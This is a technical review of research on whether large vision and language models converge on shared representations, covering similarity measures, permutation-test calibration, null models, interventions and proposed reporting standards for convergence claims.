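Most comparisons of large models concern the geometry of their activity rather than their mechanisms. In the best-known claim of this kind, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and better models should recover more of that world.

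Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models that processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) that processed the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. The match was closest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, but the trend also held for vision models trained without text.

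The effect was small. The highest similarity was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Why might models converge?

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect models to grow more alike as they improve. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which stops large models from using their extra capacity to represent the same data in complicated and idiosyncratic ways. The first reason fits the grid-cell results, where additional requirements made hexagonal modules appear more reliably.

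They also described what the shared representation might be. In their idealised world, events happen one after another, and each type of data records every event without losing any information. A model learns to tell whether two observations happened close together in time. Its best representation satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, for example, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant. This is true whether the model sees pictures of the events or reads about them, because the probabilities are the same.

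Captions leave out most of what is in an image, and images can't easily express ideas such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that how similar models trained on two kinds of data can become is limited by the information the data share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase the similarity. They also noted that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which may explain some of the convergence.

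### Two measures of similarity

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and count how many appear in both sets:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

They used k = 10, so a score of 0.16 means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairwise similarities at once. Let X and Y hold the activity of the two networks, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is

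CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one network's activity is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. The two small networks that track a loop of four stops therefore have a CKA of 1, although their units respond differently.

The two measures can give very different scores for the same pair of networks. Suppose two networks each place six photographs along a line, two each of cats, dogs and cars. Network A puts the cats at 0, the dogs at 1 and the cars at 5. Network B puts the cats at 0, the cars at 1 and the dogs at 5. If the two photographs of each kind are almost at the same point, each is the other's nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But CKA is only 0.02, because the networks arrange the three groups differently.

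Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found "a very weak trend", even among models of the same type. They argued that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a reasonable defence of mKNN, but it means that they supported a hypothesis about the whole representation with evidence about neighbourhoods.

### How size can inflate the scores

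*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can seem more alike even if they have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. With many units and few inputs, there are so many directions in activity space that two unrelated networks will share some structure by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA when the inputs of one network are randomly shuffled:

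average CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensionality that also affects predictions of brain recordings. For n inputs and d independent Gaussian features, PR is about nd/(n + d), so two unrelated networks of width d have a CKA of about d/(n + d). The chance level for mKNN is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

| Width divided by number of inputs | CKA of unrelated Gaussian features | mKNN of unrelated networks (k = 10, n = 1,024) |
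|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The smallest and largest ratios in the table are the extremes among the models Gröger and colleagues tested. Real activity is concentrated in fewer directions than Gaussian noise, so its chance level is lower, but that level can still rise with model size.

The other problem is depth. No one knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of passing a threshold by accident. With 12 layers in each model there are 144 pairs, and the chance that at least one passes is 76% if the pairs are independent. If one of the models has 32 layers, there are 384 pairs and the chance is 98%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the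 real effect is smaller, but extra depth still makes an accidental high score more likely.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum, as before.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and calculate the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
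4. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

In simulations with unrelated random features, raw scores rose with width and depth, while calibrated scores stayed at about zero. The shuffle in step 2 also has to include the search for the best layers, because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, deeper models still got inflated scores.

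### What was left after the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For another global measure, based on the best rotation of one representation onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85.

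Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. As models become more capable, their representations increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but the distances between inputs do not become more alike. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no similarity after calibration. They found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models, although only the larger video models showed the trend in mKNN, which measures how many nearest neighbours two representations share.

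Two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The converse does not hold, because the two networks in the example with six photographs share neighbourhoods but differ in overall geometry.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can distort comparisons between small and large models. When a score is the maximum over pairs of layers, its calibration threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, even if the best match is between two other layers. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.20, so calibration reverses their order. If the large model's high threshold comes from a layer unrelated to its best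 match, the reversal is weak evidence of how similar the models are.

They tested this on four families of language models, measuring how strongly CKA with vision models rose with size within each family:

| Family | Correlation with size, raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

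The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose either the middle or the last layer of each model in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero also showed the trend.

They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend in either family. Not all of their predictions were correct. For example, they expected calibration to weaken the Pythia trend noticeably, but it did not.

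Huh and colleagues capped extreme activity values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step and compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ models with vision models, the correlation between model size and similarity went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. In that family, whether larger models become more or less similar to vision models depends on whether the researcher caps a few extreme values. Whether global geometry converges therefore remains open, and the local trend is less secure than the permutation test alone suggests.

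### Relationships without distances

CKA is global and depends on distances, while mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so for each model they connected the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length that joins every input. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared.

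After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size, as it did for mKNN. You et al. then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if its distance differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in distance reduced the weight by about 60%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the new measure can only subtract from the old one. More informatively, the trend with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

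Shi and colleagues dispute the global part. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the tree mostly repeats a local measure. Data from You and colleagues also suggest this, since their tree scores and mKNN scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Links other than those to nearest neighbours did overlap more than chance in most pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with model size.

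### How detailed is the agreement?

With only 1,024 images, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The mKNN between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same type of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

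Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models might be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers kept k at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. With a million examples, the trend with language-model capability disappeared for k = 10 and returned for k = 10,000.

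Shi and colleagues respond that keeping k fixed in a larger collection means comparing the models at shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. In their measurements, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, about 14% between two vision models, and about 1% between two copies of a language model trained from different seeds. The change of scale affects every pair, so it can't by itself explain why vision and language models lose so much more. The two accounts are compatible if these models share broad categories but arrange the examples within them differently.

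Missing information in the captions is another possible cause. Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions with the help of an AI model, which increased the similarity, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, a measure that ranks all pairwise distances had reached only 51% to 58% of its value when comparing two vision models. CKA, which depends mostly on a few dominant directions, had reached 83% to 92%.

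The trend may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that the newer ones did not continue the trend reported by Huh and colleagues on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Their similarity to vision models levelled off as they became more capable. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues agree, however, that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same type are.

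### Are untrained models already alike?

A high similarity score is evidence of convergence through learning only if training produced it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether it did in 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared their activity at the last word or symbol of each problem. They repeated the comparison on untrained versions with random weights.

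The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes the models less alike. Architecture had a similar influence on the small recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared.

The CKA scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not correct them for width. With 800 inputs, unrelated Gaussian features would score about 0.71 at a width of 2,000 and 0.86 at a width of 5,000, so the untrained models' score could be mostly due to chance. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because overlap among the five nearest neighbours was also higher in the untrained models than in the trained ones (0.592 compared with 0.435), and the chance level for that measure is below 0.01.

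An untrained network still passes on some information about its input, so two problems with similar wording, or with the same final words, may produce similar activity in any transformer. Training could replace this superficial similarity with similarity based on meaning, and the total score could fall even as the models came to share more knowledge. Trained models may therefore have learned something in common despite the control result, but a raw score of 0.6 is not evidence that they have. The control also covers only language models with broadly similar designs, so we can't infer from it how alike an untrained vision model and an untrained language model would be.

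Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Each group had a little over 200 problems, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. If models become alike because they represent reality correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on easy problems everywhere, not just in mathematics.

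### Shared attributes and linear structure

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why models would share neighbours but not distances. It assumes that a model represents each object approximately as a sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes, such as being red or being an animal. An object's attributes are the same for every model, but how much weight each attribute gets depends on the model.

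Object A might have four attributes, sharing three with object B and the fourth with object C. If a model gives all four attributes equal weight, A's similarity is 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C. In another model that puts more weight on the fourth attribute, the similarities might be 0.64 and 0.36. The distances differ between the two models, but B is A's nearer neighbour in both.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features from a range of models. The sparse representations were often more similar across vision and language models than the original activity was. Individual features vary across seeds, but this matters less here because the comparison is about which inputs have similar sets of features.

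Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as one would expect if it came from having too few examples to learn from. If so, more training data should make models more alike.

On this account, width can also have a real effect. A wider model can better keep the directions of different attributes nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less. Bangachev and colleagues favor this explanation for the higher CKA of wider models over the one based on chance. Both can be true, since shuffling the inputs directly measures how much of the CKA is due to chance, and a real effect could add to that.

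### Translating between models

If two models have the same geometry, we should be able to translate the activity of one into that of the other. Huh and colleagues cite several successes. In one, a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for the combined system to caption images. But training such a map requires paired examples, and a flexible map can rely on a correspondence that neither model uses.

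Translation without matched examples is a harder test, and Huh and colleagues predicted that convergence would make it possible. Jha and colleagues (2025), cited by Koepke and colleagues, translated in this way between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models represent inputs. The method relies on cycle consistency, which means that if one translator takes an embedding from model A to model B and another takes it back, it should return to where it started. Any reversible scrambling would pass that test, so methods of this kind also require the translated embeddings to be distributed like real ones from model B.

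This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. If four inputs formed a perfect square in both models, there would be eight equally good ways to lay one square on the other, and no way to tell which was right. Successful translation is therefore evidence that the models share geometry beyond each input's few nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues caution that results like these come from restricted settings and do not scale to real collections of images and text.

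*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the idea from how models represent inputs to how their activity affects their outputs. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matched these directions between language and vision models. Rotation preserves all distances, so this is a claim about global geometry. However, it applies to the directions for words, not to the activity that images or captions produce.

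The researchers also tested whether the match affects a model's behavior. They took a word's direction from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to part of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model identified the corresponding object, but only in the part of the image where they had added the direction. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the direction changed the second model's output. But that model was trained on text as well as images, so the experiment does not show that a model trained only on images would respond the same way.

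## What should be shown before claiming that models converge?

The same few errors recur in the disputes over grid cells, modular addition and large models. Researchers select the best unit or layer without accounting for how many they searched, test many seeds but only one setting, or assume that similar activity means a shared mechanism. Seven requirements would catch most of these errors.

| Requirement | Error it catches | Status |
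|---|---|---|
| 1. State what is compared, on which inputs, and which differences don't matter | Two studies use the same words for different claims | Long discussed, proposed as a reporting rule in 2026 |
| 2. Report every run and the population it came from | A rare success looks typical | Repeated runs are common, full reporting less so |
| 3. Put a null model through the whole analysis | The best of many random scores looks like a discovery | Established in statistics, recent in comparisons of networks |
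| 4. Vary architecture, loss, target and seed separately | An effect of one setting looks general | Common for small networks |
| 5. Check whether the target or regulariser contains the result | Training only reproduces an assumption | Generalised from the grid-cell dispute |
| 6. Test by intervention that the network uses the structure | A by-product looks like a mechanism | Established in interpretability |
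| 7. Predict something not yet seen | An explanation made to fit looks like a successful test | Established in science, rare in this field |

The list as a whole is a synthesis, not a published standard, and published guidance is narrower. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, gives only a few general recommendations, such as choosing a measure that suits the models' training objective.

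*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fuller workflow for reporting explanations of trained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond because the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The workflow covers null models, uncertainty, rival explanations and the scope of the claim, but it has no check for whether the training target already contained the result.

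### Say which differences don't matter

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it names the changes that leave the representation the same. All the versions that these changes can turn into one another form an equivalence class. Two networks have converged, in the chosen sense, if their representations belong to the same class. Three choices are common:

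| Changes that don't matter | What they preserve | Measures that ignore these changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, and shifts | Number of dimensions, which points lie on a line | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, and shifts | Angles, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours | CKA, mKNN |
| Rotations, reflections, and shifts | Distances | Procrustes distance |

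The choice of similarity measure can decide whether models appear to converge. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map cannot give a meaningful score when a network has more units than the researcher has inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, a linear map can almost always turn one network's activity into another's exactly, even if both networks are random. At the other extreme, Yao and colleagues point out that models with different widths and objectives generally cannot match in absolute distances.

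Similarity measurements can also depend on where in the network researchers read the activity. A transformer's attention multiplies each coordinate of a "query" by the same coordinate of a "key" and adds up the products. If we triple the second coordinate of every query and divide that coordinate of every key by three, the model's outputs stay the same, but the cosine similarity of the queries (1, 0) and (1, 1) falls from 0.71 to 0.32. Angles between queries therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

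Researchers also can't swap activity between two networks just because it belongs to the same class. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that rotating a layer's activity preserves the network's function only if the next layer's weights rotate to match. For example, the two small networks that track a loop of four stops have a CKA of 1. But a readout that reports "north" when both of network A's units are positive would never report it for network B, because one of B's units is zero at every stop.

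Researchers can fix the measure, layer, inputs and permitted changes before comparing models. They can also test the measure on models whose true similarity they know. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, provides such models for images, language and graphs.

### Report every run and where it came from

Suppose three networks that differ only in seed all develop the same feature. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of three successes is p³, which is 5% when p is 0.37. Three out of three therefore supports only a success rate above 37%, using a one-sided 95% bound. For n successes in n runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/n):

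| Runs, all successful | Success rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If one run fails, it takes 93 runs instead of 59 to support a rate of 95%.

Convergence is measured between pairs of networks, so it is easy to overstate the sample size. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but one unusual network affects nine of them. At most five pairs can have no network in common. If all five agree, the lower bound on the agreement rate is 55%, whereas 45 independent pairs would give 94%. In their training experiments, Shi and colleagues count only pairs with no shared runs. They call agreement reliable if the lower bound is above 90% and unreliable if the upper bound is below 80%. Otherwise, they draw neither conclusion.

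These bounds assume that the researcher did not choose which runs to report after seeing the results. Suppose a feature appears in 20% of runs whatever the settings, and a researcher tries 100 settings with three seeds each. The chance that the feature appears in all three runs at a given setting is 0.8%, but the chance that this happens for at least one setting is 55%. A paper about that setting alone would report the feature in three runs out of three, while a report of all 300 runs would show a rate close to 20%.

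### Repeat the search on a null model

If each noise unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 64% with 1,024 independent units and 98% with 4,096. Lowering that chance to 5% in the larger network would require a threshold that only about one noise unit in 80,000 passes. Researchers could instead keep the original threshold and count the units that pass. In the larger network, about four would pass by chance, and nine or more would pass in only 2% of noise networks. Counting is a better test of a claim about a population, because a real population may contain many moderately good units and no outstanding one.

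Units in a real network are not independent, so these formulas are only a guide. A safer test runs many null networks through every step of the analysis, including the choice of the best unit or layer, and compares their final scores with the real network's. If b of K null scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(K + 1). Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.005.

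Different null models rule out different explanations. Shuffling the inputs of one model tests whether the two models' responses are related at all. Comparing models with random weights shows how much of the similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs, and comparing partly trained models shows when the rest appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple classifier that used the activity of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Its success was not evidence that the network had learned anything about sentiment, because the network had not been trained.

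The shuffle also has to account for groups in the data. Twenty videos with 50 frames each are closer to 20 independent inputs than to 1,000. Gröger and colleagues note that such data need restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence within each group, for example by moving whole videos together.

### Vary the settings separately

Varying only the random seed doesn't test whether convergence depends on other settings, such as the loss. Shi and colleagues studied a simplified model in which two learners are trained on the same data about which items belong together, but with different contrastive losses, which bring related items together and push unrelated ones apart. With enough data, the order of all the distances is the same in both learners, so every item has the same nearest neighbour, but the distances themselves differ. The distances match when both learners use the same loss, so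 an experiment with only one loss would have suggested more convergence than there is across losses.

In image networks, which don't satisfy the theory's assumptions, the two losses led to even less agreement. Shi and colleagues compared 64 pairs of networks across losses, and none met their standard for agreement on nearest neighbours.

If architecture, loss and target all change together, researchers can't tell which change caused a failure. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline avoids this problem and takes fewer runs. With four architectures, three losses, three targets and 59 seeds, it takes 472 runs, compared with 2,124 for every combination. But some settings matter only in combination, as the learning rate and gradient clipping did when Li and colleagues reran the 2018 grid-cell code, so researchers should also test the combinations they have reason to suspect.

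Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that modellers describe the conditions under which a pattern does and does not appear, rather than present the pattern itself as the achievement. Those conditions define the scope of any claim that models converge.

### Look for the result in the target and the regulariser

The grid-cell dispute showed how a training target can set a lattice's spacing. Similarly, a regulariser, which penalises some solutions during training, can make different networks learn the same representation. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ changes the compressed representation but not the output, so many representations solve the task equally well.

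Without a regulariser, none of the 48 pairs of networks met the standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA with any finite amount of training data tried. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, agreement was reliable from 4,096 training examples onwards. The agreement is real, but it arises because weight decay selects one of many equally good solutions. Someone who tested only networks with weight decay could easily have attributed the agreement to the data.

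Researchers can check for this by working out which structure the target and regulariser favour before training anything. They can then separate the task from the target, as in the grid-cell controls, and train without the regulariser. If the structure appears only when one ingredient is present, the claim should name that ingredient.

### Test whether the network uses the structure

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In its broadest sense, activity represents anything it carries information about. A stricter sense also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that other parts could easily use. In the strictest sense, the activity must affect what the system does. Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention, because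 a linear decoder can show only that the information is easy to extract.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an exact version of this test. A network implements an algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. One of its examples is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result.

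For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. We can run the network on another input whose first pair differs, copy the activity that supposedly stores the result of the first check, and insert it into the original run. If that activity does store the result, the network now has a mismatch for both pairs, and the output should change to 1. A different network could add up all four inputs at once and test whether the total is even. It would give the right answer for every input, but it would have no stored result of the first check to copy.

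Interventions can mislead too. Removing a part may have no effect because another pathway takes over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites causal methods that produced explanations even for random networks. An intervention therefore needs its own null model, such as a change of the same size in a random direction.

### What does shared activity represent?

Even a structure that two networks share and use may not represent what researchers think it does. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to claims of convergence. Suppose dogs usually trigger some internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. The state could mean "dog", in which case it is sometimes wrong, or "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it is always right. Correlations fit both readings. Two models could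 share the state, including the confusion with horses, and have a perfect similarity score, but researchers couldn't tell from that score which reading is correct.

According to one family of theories, a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of indicating. Language models did not evolve, so on this view it is hard to see how their activity could represent anything. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also acquire its function through learning, design or feedback. To apply this version to a trained network, researchers would have to find out which later parts of the network use the state and how it contributes to success and failure at a task.

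Landau and Keren conclude that models may align because large datasets lead them to develop similar useful structures, which is a weaker claim than that the models converge on reality. Their argument limits what researchers can infer from the measured similarity, but it is not evidence against the similarity itself.

### Predict something new

A successful prediction is more informative if it was made before the results were known, because it could have failed. Almost any finished set of results will fit some story about convergence. The older attractor models made predictions that were later confirmed, and Schaeffer and colleagues want trained networks to meet the same standard.

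Shi and colleagues calculated that, in the simplified model with two losses, about 2^33.75 (14 billion) training examples would be enough for 90% of pairs to agree on the order of all distances among eight test inputs. At 2^34 examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed, compared with none at 2^28. They also published the predictions that failed, including several about trained image networks, so readers can see that the theory works in the simplified model but does not yet carry over to ordinary networks.

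### A worked case: two models and a calendar

Researchers might find that two language models from different developers each have a plane in which the activity for the twelve months forms a ring. They might then claim that the models have converged on the same circular calendar.

Twelve months are few inputs for models with thousands of units. If the twelve activity patterns are linearly independent, some linear projection onto a plane will show them as a perfect ring in any order, even alphabetical. Repeating the search with the names of the months shuffled would reveal this problem, because the shuffled months would form a perfect ring too. A better test is to choose the plane using nine months and see where the other three fall. The researchers should also say whether rings that run in opposite directions count as the same, and report every other concept they searched for rings.

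Two models make only one pair, so even a perfect match supports only the claim that the agreement rate is above 5%. To generalize to language models, the researchers would need more models that differ separately in architecture, loss, training text and seed. They should also examine the text itself, because writers often mention neighbouring months together, and a simple table of which words occur near each other might already contain the ring. In that case, the models may have learned the same statistic from similar text, which is a narrower finding than a general tendency to represent time as a circle.

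Researchers could intervene by rotating a model's activity for "March" by a quarter turn, or three months, and asking which month comes two months later. If the model uses the ring, it should treat March as June and answer August instead of May. They could also set some sentences in Australia to test whether the ring represents months or seasons. July should move to the opposite side if the ring represents seasons and stay in place if it represents months. Before examining a third model, they could predict that a quarter turn will shift its answers by exactly three months.

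If both models passed, they might still count months by different steps. Sun and Toneva (2026) studied a real case of this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Several models can complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models do this with one circuit and Pythia models with another.

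Sun and Toneva tested for a difference between the models' algorithms without describing either one. They made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If two models share an algorithm, a model's own variants should be no closer to it, on average, than the other model is. On a scale where 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this test, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between families.

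### Matching the wording to the evidence

The calendar example suggests a scale of claims:

| What the researchers have shown | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A linear decoder recovers the month from each model | "The month is easy to read from both models' activity." |
| The arrangements match better than a full null model allows | "The two models arrange the months similarly in these sentences." |
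| Rotating the ring changes both models' answers as expected | "Both models use a circular arrangement to count months." |
| Swapping intermediate results has the expected effect at every step | "Both models implement this algorithm for these questions." |
| 59 of 59 separate pairs agree under one set of training conditions | "Networks trained this way reliably agree." |
| Agreement survives separate changes to the settings and predicts new results | "Networks converge on this structure across the tested range." |

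The first four rows concern what two models share, and the last two concern how widely they share it. A claim of convergence needs both kinds of evidence. For example, researchers who find similar geometry in 59 pairs can say that the geometry is reliable, but they have no evidence about the algorithm.

Baker and colleagues would not rank the senses of "representation" from worse to better, because each suits different research. The scale is compatible with that view, since a study of geometry can be excellent without supporting a claim about use.

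### What if the tests cost too much?

Hardly anyone could afford to train 59 frontier models to test one claim. That justifies narrowing the claim, but not skipping the tests that need no training. Shuffling inputs, applying random rotations and resetting part of a network can all be done on a model that is already trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of these null models need a single forward pass or less, and that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

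Small models can stand in for large ones during the sweep. Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appear to use the same algorithm for the sentence about John and Mary, so researchers could study the smaller one first. Their method requires someone to have already found which parts of each model matter for the task. A sweep of small models also can't rule out a change at larger sizes, so researchers should repeat the decisive test that takes the least work, usually the intervention, on a few large models and look for a trend. Public models can help with this, but many share data and code, so they aren't all independent runs.

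Testing a fragile claim takes few runs. If a feature appears in only half of all runs, it will take two runs on average to see the first failure, and the researchers can then stop claiming that the feature appears "reliably" without finishing the sweep.

Strict standards can also hide true findings. If a feature appears in 99% of runs, a rule that requires it to appear in all of 59 runs would reject it about 45% of the time. Corrections can have a similar effect, as when calibrating the best layer pair reversed a trend in one family of language models. Researchers can limit both problems by reporting the estimated rate with its bounds, giving raw scores next to corrected ones, and choosing one or two layers in advance so that they have less to correct for.

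The stricter tests are also unnecessary for early work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory studies, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Someone who finds a ring of months in two models could publish it as a possible similarity between those models before running the stricter tests, and report how many other patterns they looked for.
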